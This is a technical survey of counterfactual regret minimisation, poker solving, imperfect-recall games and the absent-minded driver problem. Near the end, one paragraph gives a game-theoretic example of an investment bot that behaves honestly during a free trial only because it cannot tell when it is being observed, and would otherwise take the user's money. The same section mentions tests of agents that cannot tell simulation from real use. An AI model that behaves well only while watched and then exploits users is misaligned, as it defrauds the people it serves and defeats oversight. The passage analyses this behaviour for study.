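| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1/12 | 1/6 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/12 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 0 | 2/3 | −1/18 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 7/36 |

Against a player who calls half the time, betting and checking the jack are equally good for player 2. Her regrets in round 1 are therefore 0, and she bets half the time in round 2. Player 1 always calls in round 2, so she then stops bluffing. He keeps calling for two more rounds because his total regret for folding is still negative. The strategies keep overshooting like this, but their averages settle down. The only profile in which neither player can gain by changing strategy has player 1 calling half the time and player 2 betting the jack a third of the time, so the averages approach this fixed profile.

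Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ (2014) resets negative totals to zero after every round. In the table, player 1's total for folding would then be 1/6 after round 3, equal to the total for calling, so he would already fold half the time in round 4. This change makes convergence much faster in practice.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that regret matching keeps a player's average regret below $\Delta\, n \sqrt{m}/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the difference between her highest and lowest payoffs, $n$ is the number of her infosets and $m$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. For Kuhn poker the bound is about $34/\sqrt{T}$, so it takes about 11.5 million rounds to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01 chips. The bound allows the number of rounds needed to grow with the square of the number of infosets, but in their poker experiments the rounds needed grew only in proportion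 to the number of infosets.

Other methods guarantee an error that shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but they have usually done worse than CFR in large games. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) narrows this gap with a variant of regret matching in which the norm of the vector of totals never decreases. Used within CFR, this variant reaches the $1/T$ rate in two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium where each player's own reach is positive at all her infosets. Kuhn poker is such a game, because the fixed profile is an equilibrium of this kind.

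Their proof uses the decomposition with the equilibrium as the comparison strategy. An equilibrium strategy never does worse in total than the strategies it is compared with, so the local regrets, weighted by the equilibrium's reaches, add up to at least zero. The algorithm doesn't need these weights. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) applies the same argument to a version that uses each round's values as its prediction for the next. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on six games, no algorithm was best in all of them.

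### The poker experiment of 2007

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em. The full game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, far too many to solve at the time, so they built a smaller game by sorting hands into ten groups of similar strength in each betting round. Players knew which group their cards had been in at every stage so far, so the game still had perfect recall. It had $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states and 57 million infosets, about a hundred times as many states as any game solved before.

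Going through the whole tree in every round would have been too slow, so the program drew the cards at random each time and updated only the 6,378 infosets those cards allowed. After two billion rounds, which took nearly 14 days on four processors, the best possible opponent within the smaller game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against its strategy. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure does not cover opponents who distinguish hands that the program treats as the same, and the researchers could not compute the best such opponent. They instead tested the program in the full game, where it beat two strong programs of the time by 55 and 36 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

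CFR later became the basis for programs that essentially solved this form of poker and beat professionals at the no-limit version.

### Learning from play

A program that learns by playing observes payoffs but not reach probabilities. If player 1 averages his results over all the hands in which he checked the king, faced a bet and called, he estimates the normalised value $Q_i(I,a)$, because the average excludes all other hands. Reinforcement learning normally uses such estimates, while CFR needs counterfactual values.

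Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, set these two values beside a third, the trajectory value, which weights each node by its full reach probability. For player 1 with the king after a check and a bet, the fixed profile gives:

| Value | Weight on each node | Calling | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised value | belief | 2 | −1 |
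| Counterfactual value | counterfactual reach | 1/9 | −1/18 |
| Trajectory value | full reach probability | 1/18 | −1/36 |

The trajectory value is also the rate at which the player's overall payoff rises with the probability of the action. Policy gradient methods, which adjust a strategy in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest, therefore follow trajectory values. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with perfect recall the trajectory value is the player's own reach times the counterfactual value. They also connect CFR with actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates values and an actor adjusts the strategy. The actor typically uses an action's advantage, $Q_i(I,a) - V_i(I)$, which is the local counterfactual regret divided by the infoset's total counterfactual reach.

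Within one round, the choice between these values doesn't affect which action looks best, because the weights at an infoset are the same for every action. Over many rounds it can, because the weights change with the strategies. Suppose the counterfactual regret for an action alternates between +1 in rounds when the player's own reach is 1/4 and −1/2 in rounds when it is 1/2. Weighted by own reach, the regrets sum to zero over each pair of rounds, but the total counterfactual regret grows by 1/2.

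Srinivasan and colleagues originally overlooked this and later had to correct their regret bound for policy gradient learning. The corrected bound includes a term that grows linearly with the number of rounds, so it no longer guarantees convergence. In their experiments on Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with two betting rounds, the learned strategies still came close to equilibrium.

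Liu and colleagues obtain a guarantee by keeping the weights from changing quickly. In their algorithm, QFR, a player learns more slowly at earlier infosets than at later ones, so her reach at an infoset barely changes while her strategy there adapts. The players also explore a little, and the game includes a small reward for randomising. Liu and colleagues prove that at least one of the strategies produced during learning comes close to an equilibrium of this modified game. In tests on four small games, including Kuhn poker, QFR found strategies that were harder to exploit than those of CFR and CFR+ when all three algorithms learned from single sampled hands.

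### Importance weights and variance

CFR can also learn from sampled hands if it corrects for the sampling. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced one way to do this in 2009, a form of Monte Carlo CFR called outcome sampling. The program plays one hand per round and divides the payoff by the probability of the player's own choices in that hand, a correction called an importance weight. If the program samples the opponent's and chance's moves at the usual rates, their probabilities need no correction, because the hands already turn up as often as the counterfactual reach requires.

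Suppose player 1 checks the king with probability $p$ and always calls a bet. The hand KJ-check-bet-call comes up with probability $p/18$ and pays 2, so the program records $2/p$ when it happens and 0 otherwise. The average is 1/9 for any $p$, which is the correct value. But the variance is about $4/(18p)$, or roughly 0.4 if he checks half the time and 22 if he checks 1% of the time. In longer games, more of these probabilities are multiplied together, and *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) proves that under some conditions the variance grows exponentially with the length of play.

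A partial remedy is to keep the player from sampling any action too rarely. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) has her choose at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and follow her current strategy otherwise. The strategy she plays then differs from the one whose regret the algorithm measures. *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (2026) points out that such methods can still find an equilibrium, but that their guarantees do not bound what a player loses while learning.

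External sampling avoids dividing by the player's own probabilities by trying all of her actions and sampling only those of chance and the opponent. This requires a simulator that can return to earlier positions, and it explores roughly the square root of the size of the tree in each round. Liu and colleagues estimate that in Stratego this would be more than $10^{200}$ infosets, compared with at most 4,000 in a single game. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) improves external sampling by changing how the program draws the cards, while leaving the regret estimates as they were.

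Davis, Schmid and Bowling (2019), in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games*, reduce the noise by starting with a guess at each action's value. If the program doesn't sample an action, it uses the guess. If it samples the action, it adds to the guess the difference between the sampled payoff and the guess, divided by the probability of sampling the action. The estimate is right on average however bad the guess is, and if the guess is exact, it has no variance from that point in the hand onwards. In Leduc poker, separate guesses for each node worked better than one guess for each infoset. The program can see both players' cards during training, so it doesn't need to average over them. It still has to divide by the probability that the player's own choices brought play to the infoset.

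Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, remove the importance weights. Their program, ARMAC, stores its past strategies, and in each training hand the opponent uses one of them, picked at random. A critic given all the cards estimates the advantage of each action, and a network given only the player's own information learns the average of these estimates. Because the opponent's strategy comes from a random round, rounds in which she often brings play to the infoset contribute more hands to the average. In the earlier example with the queen, where player 2's bets were rare in one round and common in the next, the network would learn that calling is worth 7/11 of a chip less than folding, which has the correct sign.

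The learned average equals the total counterfactual regret divided by a positive number that is the same for all actions at the infoset. Regret matching gives the same strategy with or without that factor, so the program can learn a normalised quantity as long as it sums over the rounds before normalising. However, errors in the critic bias the result.

Even without importance weights, a program needs enough hands that reach each infoset. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) proves that the number of rounds needed to learn all normalised action values from sampled play grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the smallest reach probability.

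Recent evidence favours simpler methods when neural networks represent the strategies. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed the exact exploitability of learned strategies in five large games. Across more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on CFR did no better than generic policy gradient methods such as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Policy gradient methods also have a variance problem. PPO estimates an action's advantage from the sampled moves that followed it. Because equilibrium strategies randomise, the estimate stays noisy even if the critic is exact. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, average over possible later actions instead of relying on the sampled ones. In medium-sized games, this made the learned strategies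 over 15 per cent less exploitable than those of carefully tuned alternatives.

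## Beliefs and values when players forget

A player with perfect recall can ignore her own earlier choices when forming beliefs about which node she is at, because her own reach is the same at every node of an infoset. If she forgets something that influenced those choices, her own reach can differ between the nodes, and she has to treat her past behaviour as evidence about where she is. This can happen even if no play passes through the same infoset twice.

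### The forgotten card

If player 1 in Kuhn poker forgets his card after checking, his three later information sets merge into one with six nodes. The table compares his true belief under the fixed profile with the weights he would get from counterfactual reach alone.

| Node | Own reach | Counterfactual reach | True belief | Counterfactual reach alone | Payoff from calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
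| JQ-check-bet | 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| JK-check-bet | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/14 | 3/8 | −2 |
| QJ-check-bet | 1 | 1/18 | 2/14 | 1/8 | 2 |
| QK-check-bet | 1 | 1/6 | 6/14 | 3/8 | −2 |
| KJ-check-bet | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/14 | 1/8 | 2 |
| KQ-check-bet | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under his true belief, calling wins with probability 3/14 and is worth 3/14 · 2 − 11/14 · 2 = −8/7. Folding is worth −1, so he should fold. If he used counterfactual reach alone, he would calculate that calling wins with probability 1/4 and is worth −1, and he would wrongly conclude that the two actions are equally good.

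Counterfactual reach assumes that the player plays to reach the node. To reach all six nodes he would have to check every card, and the weights would be correct if he did. But he bets the king half the time, so he is less likely to hold it once he has checked. If he relied on these weights and always called, he would lose 1/18 of a chip more per hand than if he always folded.

His belief now also depends on his own opening strategy. If he always bet the king, KJ-check-bet would have probability zero and calling would be worth −18/13.

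Both players can adapt to the new rule. With best play, player 1 loses 1/12 of a chip per hand instead of 1/18, so forgetting costs him 1/36. He can hold his loss to 1/12 by drawing one of three plans before the deal and remembering which he drew:

- with probability 1/4, bet the jack and check the rest, then call
- with probability 1/2, bet the queen and king and check the jack, then fold
- with probability 1/4, bet the king and check the rest, then fold

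Player 2's best strategy is to bluff with the jack half the time after a check and to call with the queen half the time. Player 1 now often bets the queen, which he never does in ordinary Kuhn poker. He can also infer something about his card by remembering his plan. For example, if he drew the first plan and faces a bet, he knows that he doesn't have the jack.

### Plans the player wants to abandon

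Forgetting can also make a player want to abandon the best plan partway through. Piccione and Rubinstein gave an example in which chance picks one of two states with equal probability. The player sees the state and either stops, for a payoff of 2, or goes on. If she goes on, she forgets the state and chooses $l$ or $r$. Choosing $l$ gives 3 in the first state, $r$ gives 4 in the second, and the other two combinations give 0.

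| In the first state | In the second state | Later choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | go on | $r$ | 3 |
| go on | stop | $l$ | 5/2 |
| stop | stop | either | 2 |
| go on | go on | $r$ | 2 |
| go on | go on | $l$ | 3/2 |

The best plan is to stop in the first state, go on in the second and then choose $r$. Randomising can't improve on it, because her expected payoff is linear in each of her choice probabilities. But if she finds herself in the first state, she would like to change her plan, because stopping pays 2, while going on and choosing $l$ would pay 3.

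Whether she can gain by changing her plan depends on what she will remember. If she goes on but later follows the original plan, she will choose $r$ and get 0, so she does better to stop. If she will remember that she changed her plan, she can choose $l$ after the first state and $r$ after the second, and earn 7/2 on average. She would earn the same if she remembered the state, because she can infer it from whether she changed her plan.

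The conflict arises because the player reaches the same later infoset from both states. In the first state, she considers only the payoff from $l$ in that state. Before play, she also considers how much $l$ would reduce her payoff in the second state. With perfect recall, two different observations never lead to the same later infoset, so she can choose the best later action for each observation separately.

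### Where the regret proof breaks

The proof behind counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) factors the player's own reach probability out of the sum over an information set's nodes. Without perfect recall, that probability can differ between the nodes, in which case this step fails.

In the forgotten-card game, suppose that player 1 always calls after checking and considers switching to always folding. Folding gains him one chip against the king and loses him three against the jack. Weighting the gains at JK, QJ, QK and KJ by counterfactual reach alone gives 1/6, −1/6, 1/6 and −1/6, so his counterfactual regret for folding is 0. Weighting them by his own reach as well gives 5/36, −6/36, 6/36 and −3/36, which add up to 1/18, his true gain from switching.

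CFR can therefore fail to find an obvious improvement. Suppose that in the left-right game, where the player forgets her first move, the payoff is 1 for left then up or right then down, and 0 otherwise. CFR starts by randomising evenly at both infosets, which gives an expected payoff of 1/2. Every regret is then 0, so CFR never changes its strategy, although either winning plan would give a payoff of 1.

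*No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) gives a two-player example in which CFR does change its strategy but then gets stuck. Chance picks one of four situations, a, b, d or e, and player 1 learns only whether it is in the pair a, b or the pair d, e. He can pass for 0 or continue. Player 2 sees everything. If he continues, she ends the game in a and e, which gives him a small loss $\xi$, and lets it go on in b and d. He then forgets what he learned and guesses, and the right guess is different in b and d.

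CFR gives b and d equal weight at the guessing infoset, so he keeps guessing at random, which earns nothing on average. Continuing then loses him $\xi$ half the time and gains him nothing otherwise, so he learns to always pass. The strategies don't change from the third round on. He would do better, earning $(1-\xi)/4$, if he passed in a and b, continued in d and e, and then made the guess that is right in d.

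The last step of CFR, averaging the strategies from all rounds, can also fail. *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, by Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, gives an example in which player 1 names left or right and player 2 hears it. Player 2 can abstain and lose 1, or play on, in which case she forgets what she heard and must then name it, winning 2 if she is correct and losing 10 if she is wrong. One good plan is to abstain after left, play on after right and then answer "right". The same plan with left and right swapped is equally good. Tossing a coin to choose between the two plans earns her 1/2 on average, whatever player 1 does.

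If she averages the two plans separately at each infoset, however, she plays on half the time and answers at random. She then earns −1/2 from abstaining and −2 from playing on, or −5/2 in total. No behaviour strategy guarantees her more than −1, but player 1 can't keep her payoff below 1/2, so the game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

### Games where forgetting does no harm

Some information is safe to forget. Lanctot and colleagues prove that CFR still works in what they call well-formed games. Their test compares the game with a version in which the players forget nothing. Whenever forgetting merges two infosets of that version, there must be a one-to-one matching between the leaves beyond one and the leaves beyond the other, such that:

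- the player's payoffs at matching leaves are proportional, with one constant for all pairs
- the chance probabilities of matching leaves are also proportional
- the opponents pass through the same infosets and take the same actions on the way to both
- the forgetful player meets the same infosets and takes the same actions from the merged infoset onwards

One example is die-roll poker, in which each player privately rolls a die in each of two betting rounds and the higher total wins. Suppose players remember only their total in the second round. A player with a total of 6 may have rolled 1 then 5, or 4 then 2. He may have bet differently after a 1 than after a 4, so his belief about his first roll depends on his own strategy. But that belief doesn't matter for his decision, because both sequences lead to the same payoffs and his opponent can't tell them apart.

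The four conditions make the regrets at merged infosets proportional, so an action with positive regret at one has positive regret at the others. The guarantee also covers the original game with full memory, where the player's average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta K \sqrt{m}/\sqrt{T}$. Here $\Delta$ is the range of her payoffs and $m$ is the largest number of actions at an infoset. If all the constants are 1, $K$ is the number of infosets in the smaller, merged game.

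The forgotten-card game fails the test because the payoffs from calling with a jack, a queen and a king don't match, and player 2's possible cards are different in each case. The left-right game fails because up pays 1 after left and 0 after right.

If payoffs are only approximately proportional, the regret bound gains a term that doesn't shrink with more rounds. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in die-roll poker by adding a bonus that depends on whether the second roll is even. Regret grew with the bonus but stayed far below the bound.

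They also used two larger games to test forgetting that breaks the conditions outright. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players can't see each other's moves, so they find out that a square is taken only when they try to claim it. In Bluff, players bid on the values of hidden dice. CFR stores a number for each action at each infoset, so the table gives the number of infoset-action pairs.

| Game | What players forget | Pairs with full memory | Pairs after forgetting | Well-formed? |
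|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roll poker | first roll, except as part of the total | 2,610 | 860 | yes |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | order of failed attempts within a turn | 11,695,314 | 9,347,010 | yes |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | order of their successful moves | 11,695,314 | 1,484,168 | no |
| Bluff | all but the last eight bids | 704,643,030 | 108,323,418 | no |

In the two well-formed games, CFR did as well as it did with perfect recall. In the third row, it used 87 per cent less memory, but the regret stopped falling before it reached zero. In Bluff, regret rose steadily as players remembered fewer bids, although after millions of rounds remembering eight bids was almost as good as remembering all of them. Forgetting therefore often does little harm in practice, even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

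### How hard the general problem is

When both players have perfect recall, a linear program solves a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its tree. But in 1992, Koller and Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff.

A one-player game shows why. The game uses a logical formula made of clauses, each with three variables or their negations. A clause is satisfied if at least one of the three is true. Chance picks a clause at random, and the player sees it and names one of its variables. She then forgets everything except that variable and sets it to true or false. She wins 1 if this satisfies the clause.

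She always wins with full memory, but without it she must give a variable the same value whichever clause led her to name it. Her later choices therefore assign one value to each variable, and her best chance of winning is the largest share of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Finding this share is NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish fully satisfiable formulas from those where no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses.

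Approximate solutions are therefore also hard to find. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that, for any precision $\epsilon$ below 1/8, it is NP-complete to tell whether a forgetful player can achieve a given value or must fall short of it by at least $\epsilon$. They also restate that these problems are equivalent to polynomial optimisation. The player's expected payoff is a polynomial in her action probabilities, and any polynomial over such probabilities is the expected payoff of some forgetful player. If no play passes through the same infoset twice, no probability is multiplied by itself, so some pure strategy is always optimal, but it is hard to find among exponentially many.

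Adding opponents makes the problem harder. Carminati and colleagues classify its complexity for zero-sum games in which all nodes of an information set have the same depth. If only one side forgets, finding the best payoff it can guarantee is NP-complete for both mixed and behaviour strategies. If both sides forget, the problem is $\Delta_2^P$-complete for mixed strategies, which means that an algorithm with instant answers to NP questions could solve it in polynomial time. For behaviour strategies, it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which puts it among the problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply.

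### Forgetting to save memory in poker

Storing a complete strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em would take petabytes. Poker programs therefore solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, that treats similar hands as the same. If the abstraction has perfect recall, every distinction made in the first betting round multiplies the number of infosets in all later rounds, so the program has room for only a few distinctions in each round.

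Waugh and colleagues compared this with abstractions in which the player forgets. One program sorted hands into eight groups in each round and stored the group from every round, which gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ combinations by the last round. Another also used 4,096 groups in the last round, but based them only on the current strength of the hand and stored no earlier groups. The two strategies took up about the same space.

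In limit poker, where bet sizes are fixed, forgetting by itself made almost no difference. The gain came from using the saved space to describe the shared cards on the table. A program that did this beat the best perfect-recall program, which was about the same size, by 7 thousandths of a small bet per hand, give or take 2 thousandths.

In no-limit poker, forgetting helped much more. The program that remembered only current hand strength beat its perfect-recall counterpart by 327 thousandths of a small bet per hand. It also beat a perfect-recall program about five times larger by 134 thousandths, with a margin of error of 64. Waugh and colleagues suggest that current strength matters more in no-limit because a player may have to decide whether to call a bet of all her chips. Two of their programs with imperfect recall won the limit equilibrium event and the no-limit event at the 2008 AAAI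 Computer Poker Competition.

Most later programs, including DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, which beat professionals, ignored a hand's past and grouped hands only by how they were likely to turn out. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the finest distinctions that any such method can make. The next table gives its count of hand classes in two-player no-limit hold'em beside two others. The lossless count merges only hands that differ by a swap of suits, and the count in the last column groups hands by their prospects in every round so far.

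| Betting round | Lossless | Future prospects only | Prospects in every round so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

No cards remain to be dealt on the river, so a hand's prospects are just its chances of winning, tying and losing against a random opponent. The method distinguishes fewer hands there than on the flop. It also merges hands across different sets of shared cards, which the opponent can see, so the resulting game is far from well-formed.

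Abstractions that included history produced better strategies in tests on a smaller game, but they also had many more classes, so the comparison was not fair. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares methods with equal numbers of classes. Its own method describes a hand by its chances of winning, tying and losing in the current round and in each earlier one, then groups similar hands. The tests used a poker game with 40 cards and three betting rounds, and every method had 100, 225 and 396 classes in the three rounds. The new method's strategies were less exploitable than those from two methods that discard history, under all four ways of weighting the rounds that were tried.

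The best weighting gave the current round 16 times the weight of the first round and four times the weight of the second. Old information was therefore worth keeping, but in much less detail than new information. The method hasn't been tested in full Texas hold'em, where calculating exploitability would require too much computation.

### Teams as one forgetful player

A team whose members can't communicate during play is equivalent to one player who forgets. Carminati and colleagues construct this player by giving her the infosets of all team members. Conversely, we can split any forgetful player into a team by giving each of her infosets to a different member.

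In one example, chance picks a bit and shows it to player 1, who publicly announces 0 or 1. Player 1's teammate, player 2, and their opponent, player 3, then each guess the bit. The team wins 1 if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong, and otherwise loses 1. A single player who replaces the team knows the bit when making the announcement but has forgotten it when guessing.

If the teammates randomise separately, any information in the announcement helps player 3 as much as player 2, and the best the team can guarantee is −1/2. If they toss a coin together before play, they can agree that player 1 will tell the truth after heads and lie after tails. Player 2 then always knows the bit, while player 3 learns nothing and guesses right half the time, so the value of the game is 0.

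To solve such games, Carminati and colleagues turn them into games with perfect recall. They introduce a coordinator who sees only the information that all team members share. The coordinator gives the team a prescription, which assigns an action to every piece of private information that the member to move might hold. Prescriptions resemble the announcements to the referee in a public belief state. The coordinator never forgets, but the number of prescriptions can grow exponentially.

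Merging situations in which the team considers the same nodes possible, even if it reached them by different prescriptions, gives a smaller graph. This graph has at most $|H|(b+1)^{k+1}$ edges for each side, where $|H|$ is the number of nodes in the original game, $b$ is the largest number of actions at a node, and $k$ measures how much the teammates' private information can differ. The table compares how long two methods take to reach a precision of 0.001 in games where two players form a team against a third. One runs CFR on this graph, and the other is column generation, an earlier method that builds up the team's mixed strategy one plan at a time.

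| Three-player game | Nodes | $k$ | Building the graph | CFR on the graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 12,688 | 6 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | 25 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 10 | 16 s | 1.2 s | 7 min 23 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 66 s | 4.7 s | 0.2 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | – | 0.8 s |

The new method is much faster when teammates know nearly the same things, even if the game is large. It fails on small games where they have very different private information.

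### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures what a player loses by forgetting. It splits her information sets just enough to give her perfect recall, without showing her anything she never saw. The value of recall is her payoff in the new game divided by her payoff in the old one. In the game where the player forgets which of two states she saw, it is 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

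In a one-player game with no chance moves and no absentmindedness, the value of recall is 1, because the player can choose a plan that leads to the best leaf without having to remember her moves. In one-player games without absentmindedness, memory matters only when she remembers something she couldn't have planned, such as the result of a chance move.

Chance moves also limit the value of recall. Suppose chance picks one of $n$ symbols with equal probability, and the player sees it and has to repeat it twice. If she forgets it before the second time, she succeeds with probability $1/n$ instead of 1, so the value of recall is $n$. Berker and colleagues prove that with a single chance move, the value of recall is at most the number of outcomes of that move. For several chance moves, they give a similar bound based on how the moves branch. Calculating the value of recall exactly is NP-hard,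 and so is choosing which memories to restore when only some can be restored.

More memory can make a player worse off. In one example, an investment bot offers Alice a free trial before she hands over her money. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over (a case of absentmindedness), it behaves honestly, because it would probably be caught cheating during the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both gain. If the bot remembers the trial, it will behave well until the trial ends and then take her money. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both can lose nearly everything they would have gained.

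Without opponents, extra memory can't lower the best payoff, because a player can ignore it. But it can create new ways for her to get stuck with a worse plan that she can't improve by changing one choice. Suppose left then up pays 1, right then up pays a tiny $\varepsilon$, and anything else pays 0. A player who forgets her first move will settle on left and up. If she remembers it, she can also get stuck with a plan to go right and then up, but to choose down if she had gone left. Switching only her first move to left would pay 0, and changing only her choice after left makes no difference because she never gets there. Berker and colleagues rule out such plans by requiring them to remain stable under small random mistakes, as Kreps and Wilson did with sequential equilibrium.

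### Solving problems with forgetful agents

Designers may also want an AI agent to forget. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may share their health records only if the system deletes the records of anyone it finds unsuitable. They built 61 test problems of three kinds: searches like this one, tests in which an agent can't tell a simulation from real use, and randomly generated trees. Many involve absentmindedness.

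Because finding the best strategy is NP-hard, most of the algorithms tested look for a strategy that the player can't improve by small changes. Several use regret matching, the rule by which CFR turns regrets into probabilities, but unlike CFR they weight each node by its full reach probability, including the player's own part. In the forgotten-card game, this gives −16/36 for calling and −14/36 for folding, the same ranking as the true belief gives.

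The next table shows how often some of the algorithms finished within the time and round limits, and how often they found the best value of any algorithm tested.

| Algorithm | Finished | Best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the true optimum | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, a gradient method with adaptive steps | 98.4% | 60.7% |
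| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+, which resets negative totals to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching needs no tuning, whereas AMSGrad's results come from the best of 27 settings for each problem. In one search problem with 2.2 million nodes, both versions of regret matching reached 16.36, compared with 16.20 for gradient descent and 15.87 for AMSGrad.

In every problem in Tewolde and colleagues' main results that Gurobi solved completely, the faster methods also found the optimum, often in under a second where Gurobi took a minute or more. In one of the harder random problems, with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a strategy worth 0.69, while regret matching settled at 0.65 and gradient descent at 0.55. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all the faster methods settle on a strategy whose value is arbitrarily far below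 the optimum.

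## The absent-minded driver

When a path of play can pass through the same infoset twice, the reach probabilities of the infoset's nodes can add up to more than 1. Bayes' rule then no longer gives the player's belief, and the infoset's value can differ from the value of the plan, even if the player was certain to reach it. In 1997 Piccione and Rubinstein gave a small example of these problems, and game theorists have not agreed on what a rational player should think in it.

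### The example

A driver sits in a bar, planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. His two decision nodes therefore form one information set. He knows all this when he makes his plan.

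A pure strategy takes the same action at both intersections, so "exit" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1. Choosing between these two plans at random before he leaves can't earn more than 1 either. But he can do better by randomising separately at each intersection. If he continues with probability $p$ each time, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

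$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$. The best plan is therefore to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each one would give 5/4.

Without absentmindedness, a lone player never needs to randomise. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical case where randomising helps. In its example, a recommendation system runs on many people's phones, which cannot communicate during the day. If every copy follows the same pure strategy, all users see the same content and the company learns very little.

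### Beliefs and value at an intersection

Under the best plan, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so he expects to visit 5/3 intersections per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call a belief consistent if it matches the long-run share of visits to each intersection. His consistent belief is therefore 1/(5/3) = 3/5 for the first and (2/3)/(5/3) = 2/5 for the second. As usual, each node's reach probability is divided by the sum over the information set, but here that sum is an expected number of visits, not a probability.

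At the first intersection the whole trip still lies ahead, so that node is worth 4/3. At the second he gets home with probability 1/3 and otherwise reaches the motel, which is worth 1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1 = 2. The infoset is therefore worth

$$\tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac43 + \tfrac25 \cdot 2 = \tfrac85.$$

In the bar, he was certain he would reach an intersection, and he valued the plan at only 4/3. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that before he left, he would consider 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip, but he would refuse it as soon as he reached an intersection. The table shows where the extra value comes from.

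| Play | Probability | Payoff | Visits to the infoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at the first intersection | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Exit at the second intersection | 2/9 | 4 | 2 |
| Drive on to the motel | 4/9 | 1 | 2 |

The average payoff per trip is 4/3. The average per visit is 8/5, because the two plays with good payoffs each count twice.

Nobody has to change a plan for this to happen. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), describe a passenger who makes no driving decisions. His trip ends at A after one intersection half the time. Otherwise it passes a second intersection and ends at B or C, with probability 1/4 each. At every intersection he can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the trip ends at C. Before the trip, and at the first intersection, a ticket loses $5 on average. At the second it gains $20, because C is now as likely as B. He can't tell the intersections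 apart, so suppose he buys a ticket whenever he can. His average profit is

$$\tfrac12(-30) + \tfrac14(-60) + \tfrac14(200-60) = 5$$

dollars. He is right to refuse a ticket before the trip and right to buy one on the road.

### Z-consistent beliefs and the money pump

Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a rival rule, Z-consistency. It divides the probability of each complete play equally among the play's visits to the information set, so a play with more visits gets no extra weight. Exiting at the first intersection has probability 1/3, all of which goes to the first node. The other two plays have a total probability of 2/3, half of which goes to each node. The driver then believes that he is at the first intersection with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3.

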